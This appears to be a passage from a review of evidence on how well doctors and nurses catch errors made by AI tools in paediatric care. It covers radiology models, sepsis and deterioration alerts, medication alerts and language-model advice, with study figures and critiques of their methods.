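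The doctors read 41 X-rays without AI, 40 with a reliable model and 44 with a model that the researchers deliberately trained on wrong labels. The second model often mistook drains, other devices or gas within the bowel wall for free air. Nobody told the doctors there were two models. The table shows how many wrong results each group caught.

| Readers | Accuracy without AI | Errors of the reliable model | False alarms of the flawed model | Misses of the flawed model |
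|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six paediatric radiologists | 90.2% | 24 of 30 (80%) | 87 of 108 (81%) | 36 of 36 (100%) |
| Three neonatologists | 85.4% | 10 of 15 (67%) | 48 of 54 (89%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Five radiology residents | 85.9% | 12 of 25 (48%) | 73 of 90 (81%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Lee and colleagues argue that the reliable model made trainees complacent, while the flawed one made experts more vigilant. The first claim rests on five X-rays, the only ones the reliable model got wrong. The flawed model got different X-rays wrong, and these five may have been harder, since even the reliable model failed on them. Each doctor read each X-ray only once, so there are no readings of those five without AI for comparison.

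The difference between the groups is more convincing, because all the doctors saw the same five X-rays. Residents caught 48% of the errors and paediatric radiologists 80%, a much larger gap than the one between their accuracy rates without AI. Residents were also the only group to accept any of the flawed model's misses. That finding involves only six X-rays, but accepting a miss is the most dangerous error in the study, because a baby with a perforated bowel would go without surgery.

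Doctors spent about 1.5 to 2 times as long on an X-ray when they disagreed with the AI as when they agreed. Lee and colleagues' summary doesn't report how often doctors overrode the AI when it was right, so the neonatologists' good results could partly reflect a readiness to reject whatever it suggested.

### Reader experience and the mammography experiments

The best-known experiment on whether experience helps clinicians catch AI errors used adult mammograms. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

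Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice. The main reason is that the tool's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the last 40 mammograms. With that error rate, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy on those mammograms would have been about 62%. With a 5% error rate, it would have been about 77% if they had behaved in the same way. A test also lacks some of the protections of a screening programme, such as a second reader.

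The experiment may not overstate how often readers miss each error, because a tool that is wrong 30% of the time gives its users plenty of reasons to distrust it. Researchers have reported that people catch fewer errors when a system is usually reliable, and Lee and colleagues' figures for residents fit that pattern, though they don't prove it.

A newer experiment also suggests that inexperience doesn't explain the errors. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms. The AI missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer, and they spent less time looking at where the cancer was. A meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias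 in action*, appears to report the same work. Its ten readers came from the NHS breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI was wrong on nearly half the mammograms, so this test is even less like practice than the 2023 test. But it also measured the readers without AI, which makes it clearer that the wrong suggestions caused the drop.

Experience may protect better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. An expert can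 check the spot marked by a false alarm and recognise a normal variant, but has to decide to search before finding something the AI missed.

Radiologists with many years of practice may also have little experience with children. Chang and colleagues ranked their radiologists by time spent in the radiology department, and without AI, the two senior radiologists assessed bone age less accurately than the two mid-level ones. None of these experiments compared how well paediatric specialists and radiologists who mostly read adults' X-rays caught the same AI errors.

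## Whether clinicians catch errors in alerts and risk scores

A radiologist who doubts an AI reading can look at the X-ray again, but a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert has less evidence to check because the child may not look ill yet. The nurse may also have only minutes to decide, which is why FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review tools for urgent decisions. Most studies of such tools in children report how accurate the alerts are, how soon treatment starts or how many patients die. Few count how often staff reject a wrong alert or find a child whom the tool missed, but some give enough figures to estimate these rates.

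### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Suppose 10,000 children visit an emergency department and 50 of them have sepsis. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% flags 40 of the 50. It also flags 4% of the 9,950 children without sepsis, which is 398 children. Only 40 of its 438 alerts, about one in eleven, are correct, and the other ten children with sepsis get no alert.

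Finding more of the sick children would hardly improve that ratio. If the tool flagged all 50, about one alert in nine would be correct. If it still flagged only 40 but its specificity rose to 99%, it would raise about 100 false alerts, and 29% of its roughly 140 alerts would be correct. In practice, raising specificity usually means raising the alert threshold, which makes the tool miss more sick children.

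With so many false alerts, even a careless reviewer can have a high catch rate. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking at the child would correct 398 of the tool's 408 errors, or 98%, but all 50 sick children would go untreated.

For rare conditions, a single rate for how often staff catch errors is almost useless. Researchers need to report separately how often staff reject false alarms, how often they dismiss true ones, and how often they identify children the system missed.

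### A rule-based alert and the staff at the bedside

Balamuth, Alpern and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Recognition of Pediatric Severe Sepsis in the Emergency Department*, measured how much bedside staff add to an alert at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The alert used fixed rules, not machine learning. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *New Pediatric Protocol Reduces Missed Sepsis Diagnoses by 76 Percent* (2017) describes its two stages. If staff recorded a fast heart rate for the child's age or a low blood pressure, and the child had a fever or a risk of infection, the software displayed questions about circulation, mental state and high-risk conditions. A positive answer to any question triggered the full alert.

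The team then held a "sepsis huddle", a short examination and discussion, to decide whether to start the hospital's sepsis protocol. Staff worried about a child could also call a huddle without an alert.

In 96,472 visits after the hospital introduced the system, the alert fired 1,112 times, and about one in four alerts was correct. By the study's definition, 326 children had severe sepsis, and the alert flagged 86.2% of them. Clinicians identified 43 of the roughly 45 children it missed, which raised sensitivity to 99.4%. Specificity stayed at 99.1%.

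These figures overstate how well the clinicians did. The study counted a child as having severe sepsis if staff started the protocol in the emergency department, or if the child needed intensive care for severe sepsis within 24 hours. If the alert did not fire and a doctor started the protocol for a child who had only a bad cold, the study would count that child as a case the alert missed and the doctor caught. The study also could not show a huddle wrongly accepting an alert, because it counted the alert as correct whenever staff started the protocol.

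The study's other figures suggest that huddles sometimes dismissed true alerts. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians, 23.8% of the alerts, or about 265 children, led to a positive huddle and the protocol. But 25.4%, or about 282, were for children who met the definition of severe sepsis. The difference is about 17 children, or 6% of the true alerts. Some of them may have started the protocol later in the visit, so the number of wrongful dismissals could be smaller.

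The whole process still missed 4% of the children who went on to develop severe sepsis. The researchers attributed this to the complexity of the patients, especially those with developmental delays. A change in mental state is one of the warning signs, and it is presumably harder to recognise when staff don't know how the child usually behaves. A parent would know, so asking the parent might help more than adjusting the alert again.

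Sepsis detection in the emergency department rose from 83% before the hospital introduced the alert to 96% afterwards. The hospital did not randomly assign patients, so training and greater awareness of sepsis may account for some of the improvement. The clinicians' contribution is more certain because the alert did not prompt them to look at the 43 extra children.

### What happens if a doctor has to confirm each alert

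In Philadelphia, either the alert or a worried clinician could start a huddle. To save work, a hospital might prefer to have a doctor confirm each alert before anyone else responds. *Comparison of Two Sepsis Recognition Methods in a Pediatric Emergency Department* (2015), an earlier study by much the same team, shows the drawbacks this could have.

The researchers studied 19,524 emergency visits by children over 56 days old with a fever or an abnormally low temperature. Doctors assessed the children as usual. The researchers later ran an electronic alert on the same records and compared the doctors' assessments and the alert's results with the 88 confirmed cases of severe sepsis or septic shock. The counts in this table are calculated from the study's percentages.

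| Rule for identifying sepsis | Sick children found, of 88 | Children wrongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's judgement | 64 (72.7%) | 95 |
| Alert | 81 (92.1%) | about 3,220 |
| Either one | 85 (96.6%) | about 3,240 |
| Alert, then confirmed by a doctor | 60 (68.2%) | about 80 |

If the doctors had reviewed the alert's alarms, they would have rejected about 97% of the false ones, but also 21 of the 81 true ones (26%). They identified four of the seven sick children whom the alert missed, but under the confirmation rule nobody would have asked them about those four.

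Confirmation would therefore have reduced total errors from over 3,200 to about 110, but raised the number of missed children from 7 to 28. Whether that is an improvement depends on what staff do after an alert. A hospital may be able to tolerate 3,220 false alarms over that many visits if staff respond with a five-minute examination, but it could not justify so many if they respond with blood tests, a drip and antibiotics.

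The doctors never saw the alert, so the study can't show how they would have responded. Some would probably have looked again at a child they had thought was well, and they might have recognised some of the 21. Staff in the 2017 study saw the alerts and seem to have dismissed far fewer of the true ones, but the two studies defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the difference.

*When Fever Hides Fire*, a systematic review of 13 studies on recognising sepsis in children, concludes that automated screening seems most useful when combined with a structured clinical assessment. The screening tools were generally good at ruling out sepsis in low-risk children. The share of true cases they found varied with the threshold, setting and definition of sepsis.

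Alerts can also fire so often that clinicians can't realistically make a careful assessment after each one. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, 659 of 1,922 children (34.3%) set off an alert on admission. Clinicians suspected sepsis in another 35 who had no alert. Those 35 had an average heart rate of 148 beats a minute, compared with 129 among the children with alerts. The alert may have missed children with worrying readings, or the 35 may have been younger, since a baby's heart normally beats faster.

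### Machine-learned sepsis tools

Machine-learned tools can use many more items in the record than rules can, which should in principle reduce both false alarms and misses. Results from children's emergency departments are mixed so far, and most come from retrospective analyses of records.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) is the largest evaluation of a tool in use. It covers two emergency departments in one children's health system. Epic, which supplies the model, identifies the health system as Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work on the computer, and clinicians called a huddle. The researchers compared visits before and after the health system introduced the alert.

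| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admissions from emergency to intensive care | 646 (87%) | 941 (84%) |

The only clear change was that children with sepsis received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner. The ten-minute improvement in time to antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance, and the changes in deaths and admissions could be due to chance. The comparison runs from 2021 to 2024, so other changes in care may have contributed. The proportion of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, and if staff were recognising milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even without better treatment.

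The model was less accurate in Atlanta than its vendor had reported. Care could still have improved, because a huddle brings several people to the bedside and may speed up treatment whatever triggered it. The study's summary omits how many false alerts the huddles rejected and how many children the staff found that the model had missed. The faster treatment is therefore evidence for the alert and huddle together, but it doesn't show how well the huddles caught the model's errors.

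The same Epic model did much worse in New York. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports a *JAMA Pediatrics* study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight hospital sites. The model identified about 68 of the 189 children with sepsis (36%). Of its alerts, 3% were correct, which implies roughly 2,200 false alerts. It identified 22% of the Black children with sepsis, and it also did worse in children under five and in smaller hospitals.

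The last two findings are a particular problem for human review because the tool did worst where reviewers are probably least able to make up for its errors. The researchers warned of a "false sense of security", in which staff put off examining a child because no alert has fired. Such a delay would be an error of omission.

TechTarget says clinicians can be nearly certain that a child without an alert does not have sepsis, because the model's negative predictive value (the share of unflagged children who are free of the disease) is 99%. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because only about 0.1% of the children had sepsis, so someone with no tool who assumed that every child was free of it would be right 99.9% of the time.

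Epic objected that the study judged its model by the Phoenix criteria, a recent consensus definition of sepsis, although hospitals may use other definitions. The objection has some merit. *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (Children's Hospital Association, 2026) notes that the Phoenix criteria identify a smaller and sicker group than some earlier definitions, and *Predicting pediatric sepsis* (Joseph and Kaplan, 2025) notes that the criteria were explicitly not designed for screening.

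The objection explains the false alarms better than the misses. Some children counted as false alarms under Phoenix may have had sepsis by a broader definition, but a tool meant to find a broad group of children with sepsis should still find most of the sickest ones, and it found about a third. Epic also says each hospital validates and configures the model for its own patients. If so, the difference between Atlanta and New York is a reason for every hospital to test the tool locally, because neither hospital's result predicts how the tool will perform at a third.

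An alert can also be correct but come too late to be useful. TechTarget cites a 2024 University of Michigan report on Epic's separate model for adults, which flagged some high-risk patients only after staff had recognised sepsis. Clinicians would agree with every such alert, which would make both the tool and the review look better than they were. The Atlanta researchers accounted for the timing of alerts when they measured accuracy, and other evaluations should do the same.

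### A narrower model and a wider one

Running a tool only on children who are already at higher risk can reduce false alarms. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model*, a preprint, describes a model for emergency patients who have had a rapid dose of fluid and are waiting to move to intensive care, but have not yet received antibiotics. Staff already know these children are seriously ill, and the model is meant to prompt them to consider infection as the cause.

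The researchers ran the model silently on 1,058 visits and measured a sensitivity of 85.3% and a specificity of 60.5%. Those percentages are consistent with 34 cases of critical sepsis, of which the model detected 29, and about 405 false alarms. Only about one alert in fifteen would then have been correct, even though the group's sepsis rate of about 3% was many times that of an ordinary emergency department. That many false alarms may be acceptable if staff respond by reconsidering antibiotics for a child who is going to intensive care anyway.

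The new model distinguished children with critical sepsis from those without it much better than a vendor's model did. Given one randomly chosen child from each group, the new model would score the child with critical sepsis higher 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the vendor's model and 50% for guessing. The trial was silent, meaning staff did not see the alerts, so they never had to decide whether to believe one.

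A larger project instead looks for children who don't yet seem seriously ill. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used records from 2016 to early 2020 at five US health systems to build models for children aged two months to 17 years, then tested the models on visits in 2021 and 2022. The researchers excluded children who already had sepsis during the period when the models' input data were collected. PECARN, the paediatric emergency research network whose hospitals supplied the records, says the models use data from the first four hours of emergency care to predict sepsis up to 48 hours before organs begin to fail.

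A nurse can't confirm or reject such a prediction on the spot, as she could a claim that the child has sepsis now, because she may find nothing wrong even when the alert is right. Elizabeth Alpern, who worked on these models and on the Philadelphia alert, told the Children's Hospital Association, "This isn't about pushing a button and launching a full sepsis response". She suggests closer observation, a delayed discharge or earlier antibiotics. Observing a child for a few more hours is a sensible response to an alert that nobody can check yet, because it does little harm if the alert is wrong and gives staff another chance to notice sepsis if it is right.

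PECARN says the models still need prospective testing. It does not settle how alerts should reach clinicians or how clinicians should respond.

### Scores that predict deterioration

Other tools predict whether a child on an ordinary ward will need intensive care, whatever the cause. Patel, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical assessment of the criticality index*, examined the errors of one such model at Children's National Hospital in Washington. The model is a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results, treatments and the intensity of care, such as how often staff measure vital signs.

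The researchers set the model to a sensitivity of 90% for predicting which children would be in intensive care 6 to 12 hours later. That figure seems to include children who were already in intensive care and stayed there. A warning would be most useful for the 139 children who moved there from a ward. The model predicted 104 of these transfers and missed 35, a sensitivity of about 75%.

Two doctors with training in paediatric intensive care reviewed the records of all 139. The missed children differed from the others in several ways:

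- Their median age was nine and a half years, compared with about a year and a half for the children whom the model identified.
- Respiratory failure was the main diagnosis in 40% of them, compared with 62.5%.
- One of the 35 had been receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose before the transfer, compared with 30 of the 104.
- Staff had been measuring heart and breathing signs hourly in 37% of them, compared with 64%.

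Nurses measure vital signs more often when they are worried about a child, so a model that uses the frequency of measurements partly learns from the nurses' concern. It will tend to give high scores to children whom staff are already watching and low scores to those they are not. When a low score reassures a nurse, it may partly reflect her own earlier lack of concern.

The study can't show how often this happened. Staff eventually recognised that all 35 children needed intensive care, but the review does not show whether a correct prediction would have brought them there sooner. The review did give the hospital a description of the children the model tends to miss, which nurses could use like a list of fractures that an X-ray reader overlooks.

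Atlanta is also developing a deterioration tool, called ACCORD, with engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In September 2026 the team was still working on the model, the display and user testing, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Aims to Catch Critically Ill Children* (2026). Nurses have helped design the tool from the start. The article notes that sudden deterioration is rare, so nurses get few chances to learn its early signs. They will also get few chances to learn what a correct alert looks like. Training with recorded cases, some with wrong scores, could give them that practice and would let the hospital measure how many wrong scores they catch.

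### A heart-rate monitor for premature babies

Studies of sepsis and deterioration tools in older children mostly compare records, but in newborn care, researchers have run a randomised trial of a monitor's effect on survival. The HeRO monitor, from the University of Virginia, detects heart-rate patterns that often accompany sepsis in premature babies and displays a score. According to Bowman's *UVA Children's at Forefront of Technologies That Signal Early Illness, Prevent Death*, the trial was the largest randomised trial in very small premature babies up to that time. Displaying the score was associated with 40% lower sepsis-associated mortality.

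The 40% reduction is relative: if 15 of every 100 babies with sepsis would have died without the monitor, nine would have died with it. The account comes from the institution that developed the monitor, but a randomised trial that measures deaths is much stronger evidence of benefit than a comparison of treatment times before and after an alert was introduced.

The trial tested the display of the score, so its result combines the monitor's accuracy with everything the staff did in response, and is not evidence that staff caught the monitor's errors. Deaths could have fallen whether staff were good at telling true warnings from false ones or simply took blood from every baby whose score rose, in which case some babies gained from early treatment and others had needless tests.

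The same distinction would apply to a trial of software that detects seizures in newborns. The trial might find that the software helps staff recognise more seizures, or that it improves outcomes, with fewer babies having lasting brain damage. To learn whether doctors catch the software's errors, the researchers would have to go through the recordings, identify each false alarm and missed seizure, and check whether the doctor gave or withheld medicine because of it.

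In *Clinical Applications of AI*, Brynne Sullivan, who directs the centre at the university that develops these monitors, tells Drummond that many features of a newborn unit affect how much staff use a system. She plans to study implementation more closely in future trials. That work could naturally include recording how staff respond to individual scores.

### Overridden medication alerts

Prescribing software has long used fixed rules, for example to warn a doctor when a dose is too high for a child's weight. Doctors can usually override the warning, and a hospital can easily count how often they do. The count is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate overrides that correctly reject a bad alert from those that dangerously dismiss a good one.

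Suppose two children's hospitals each have 1,000 dose alerts in a month, of which 900 are needless and 100 concern a dangerous prescription. Doctors at the first hospital override 880 needless alerts and 20 important ones. Doctors at the second override 820 needless alerts and 80 important ones. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, but the second lets through four times as many dangerous prescriptions.

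To tell justified overrides from harmful ones, a pharmacist has to review a sample of them, with the doctors' reasons if the log records them. An override is justified if the child's recorded weight is out of date, or if a cancer specialist has deliberately chosen a high dose and arranged the right monitoring. It is harmful if the doctor has misplaced a decimal point and dismissed the warning out of habit.

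Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and follow an incorrect alert. In the general prescribing experiment, incorrect alerts led to more errors. A hospital that makes alerts harder to override because its override rate is high could cause more of these errors.

Findings about rule-based alerts don't apply directly to alerts from machine-learning models. An alert based on a dose rule can state the limit the order exceeds, but a model that learned from past prescriptions might warn only that an order is unusual, and the doctor would have to guess why. The model might raise fewer needless alerts, but it could also miss a mistake that doctors at the hospital make often, because that mistake would not look unusual in its data.

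### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Some of the clearest evidence on how people respond to wrong risk scores about children comes from outside health care. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software scored each report from 1 to 20 and marked investigation as mandatory, unless a supervisor approved dismissal, for those with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, which created a natural experiment. Workers were less likely to follow mistaken mandatory labels, but they still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports marked mandatory. They also responded to scores that were too low. Among reports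 with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These scores were wrong because they differed from what the model should have produced, so the study does not show whether workers could recognise a mistake in the model itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records as well as the score, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. A nurse who has always had a sepsis score when assessing feverish infants would lack that earlier experience.

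## Whether clinicians catch errors in language-model advice

A sepsis score is a single number, but a language model asked about the same child gives a doctor several paragraphs to check. These may include a list of possible diagnoses, a dose and a follow-up plan, and any sentence could be wrong. A correct diagnosis can come with a dangerous dose, so the doctor can't simply accept or reject the whole answer.

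### Errors in fluent text

A language model generates an answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation at each step, which is often but not always true. Suppose a doctor asks about a five-week-old baby with a fever. The answer might cite a guideline that doesn't exist, which the doctor can discover by looking for it. Or it might give a plan that would be sensible for an older child but leaves out a test that a young baby needs. Nothing on the screen would point to that omission, so the doctor would have to know already that the baby needs the test.

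Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews of AI scribes, which draft notes from a consultation. The drafts left out content, attributed statements to the wrong person and contained subtle fabrications, and no system was consistently free of errors. Wrong attribution is a particular risk with children because a parent usually does much of the talking. For example, a mother's penicillin allergy could be recorded as her son's.

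A language model can also give reasons for its advice, but it generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text. Like other explanations added after the fact, the reasons may be medically sound and still have played no part in producing the answer. A doctor can still check whether they fit the child, for instance by looking for a rash that the answer mentions.

Language-model advice also takes longer to check than a marked image. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but Sánchez points out that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

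### Answers drawn from hospital guidance

Some children's hospitals try to prevent invented answers by restricting the assistant to guidance their own clinicians have written. The usual technique is retrieval. The hospital splits its approved documents into short passages. When a doctor asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. If the answer links to the passages, the doctor can read the original.

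Seattle Children's has built an assistant that draws on thousands of pages of its clinical pathways, which set out how to manage particular conditions. Zafar Chaudry, the hospital's chief AI officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that a new doctor can enter a child's age, weight and symptoms, and the assistant will guide them through the pathway. Experienced doctors use it to check their treatment plans. Fifty doctors each spent roughly 100 hours building and testing the assistant, and they still validate it as the hospital adds pathways.

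Cincinnati Children's has a similar platform, which it plans to sell to other organisations. The hospital told Becker's Hospital Review that answers come only from vetted material its own staff wrote. Between 40 and 50 content owners keep the protocols up to date and typically review material for patients every three years.

These are the hospitals' own descriptions, and Cincinnati has a product to sell. Neither hospital gives an error rate or says how often doctors catch a wrong answer. Seattle's 5,000 hours of doctors' time is a substantial effort, but it doesn't show how accurate the assistant is.

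A model that retrieves guidance can still give wrong advice. The search may find the pathway for children over two when the patient is ten months old, or the passage may be out of date. If the hospital has no guidance on the question, the model may answer from its general training even when instructed not to. It can also misstate a correct passage. For example, if the guidance gives a dose of 15 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 1,000 mg, an answer that omits the maximum would recommend 1,200 mg for a teenager who weighs 80 kg.

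A doctor who opened the passage would see the maximum within seconds, which is the main advantage of retrieval for human review. But a link can also reassure a doctor who never clicks on it. A passage that is correct for Cincinnati can also be wrong for a customer that stocks different drugs or has no children's intensive care unit. Cincinnati offers its members a 30-minute consultation with one of its experts, which could help them adapt a protocol but is too slow for a doctor with a sick child in the room.

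### A trial with deliberately wrong advice

The clearest test of whether doctors catch a language model's errors is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the original advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

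| | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct main diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the doctors given flawed advice named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the 62% isn't the rate at which doctors caught errors, because it can include correct diagnoses by doctors who never read the advice.

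All the doctors had been through the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. No group worked without AI either, so although doctors were less accurate with flawed advice than with good advice, they might have done no better alone. *Cognitive reshaping* reports another experiment, in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI.

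The trial is weak evidence about children's care. The patients were fictitious, and the published summaries do not give their ages or any separate result for children. The doctors also had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and were not running a ward at the same time, so doctors on a busy shift might catch fewer errors.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (also a preprint), tested a possible remedy. In it, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for the reliability of its advice on each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

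The gain is encouraging, but it may be smaller in practice. Three models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise good advice, but they are less likely to detect one they would make themselves. Models trained on similar text may share gaps in pediatric knowledge, in which case the system would show a green light beside a wrong answer.

### When the model reviews the clinician

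Laws on human review are generally written for software that makes a suggestion and a clinician who checks it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed this order with AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the clinician's decision and raise a warning if it finds a problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool in nearly 40,000 visits.

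Some evidence supports having clinicians form their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion first, and the effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation.

At Penda, the software sends the record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. Penda at first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found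 it awkward to take back.

When the order is reversed and the model reviews the clinician's plan, the catch rate measures how often the clinician's errors are caught. Catching one requires the model to raise a warning and the clinician to act on it. A wrongful override happens when a mistaken warning persuades the clinician to abandon a good plan.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the warnings. For the rest, the model ran without showing them its warnings. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

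The warnings made little difference in the opening weeks, when 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning, although only one group could see the warnings. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached its clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against colleagues on unresolved red warnings. The share of visits ending with one fell to 20% in the group with AI Consult and stayed at 40% in the other.

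The ranking treats every unresolved warning as a failure, which is risky. The doctors' ratings show how often each colour was a good guide, for visits in both groups:

| Final colour | Diagnoses rated as errors | Treatments rated as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours carry information, but more than half the diagnoses left in red were not rated as errors, so a clinician who changed them all would have abandoned many acceptable diagnoses. One clinician complained that a red warning appeared for prescribing injections even after they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Raters also found an error in a third of the treatments that ended with a green tick, and a clinician who stops checking when the tick appears would miss those errors.

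Some of the measured improvement may reflect differences in the notes rather than in care, because the raters saw only the written record and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. The raters agreed with each other only modestly better than chance on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, and patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not significantly more likely to say they felt better.

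In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a stronger method to study a similar system at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after seeing the model's feedback. Doctors at the clinic examined the same patients and assessed the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Having the doctors examine the patients helps because a well-written note is less likely to mislead a doctor who has just seen the child.

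### What the Kenyan studies show about children

About a quarter of the Penda visits were by patients aged four or under, but Korom and colleagues combined all ages in their main results and used age only to adjust them. Treatment errors were more common in younger patients, and the adjustment implies that the risk of one is about 13% higher for a newborn than for a 30-year-old. A second check would therefore be more valuable for children if it worked equally well for them, but the study doesn't show that it does.

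The safety reports include three cases involving children. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit early in the study. AI Consult had raised several red warnings that recommended oxygen and rechecking the baby's breathing. The warnings were not yet displaying reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the group without access to AI Consult, the model flagged an unsafe prescription for a newborn, but the flag was not shown to the clinician. In the third case, a clinician with AI Consult misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, and the model did not suggest a safer alternative.

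Korom and colleagues found no report in which the model's advice caused harm. This is only partly reassuring, because staff file a report when they notice a problem, and they might not connect a needless antibiotic with a warning from the software.

A later randomised trial at Penda, with nearly 10,000 patient visits, measured patient outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. The tool improved documentation and treatment planning. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, whose researchers worked on the trial, describes the tool as safe but without a significant effect on short-term outcomes. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

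Averages can also hide a large benefit to one child. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a boy home if the AI Consult software had not prompted her to consider a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the boy may need surgery.

### Nurses and AI summaries of operations

Language models also summarise records. Nurses who receive children from surgery act on these summaries, even though they contain no recommendations. At Children's Health in Dallas, an AI tool condenses surgeons' notes for the intensive care nurses. Hagland (2026) reports in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* that two of the hospital's nurse leaders presented a review of 117 summaries at a conference session in October 2026.

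Nurses rated the AI summaries above the surgeons' own on seven of nine measures, including thoroughness, usefulness and internal consistency. The AI wrote out abbreviations in plain English, which took longer to read. The summaries were also "not always accurate or up-to-date", and nurses sometimes had to stop to wonder whether a sentence was what the surgeon had meant.

A summary can therefore be better in most respects and still be less safe. If it is clear and complete but gives yesterday's plan for a chest drain, its clarity may make the nurse less likely to call the surgeon. Hagland doesn't report how many factual errors or omissions there were, how the nurses identified them, or how many errors a nurse would notice before acting on a summary.

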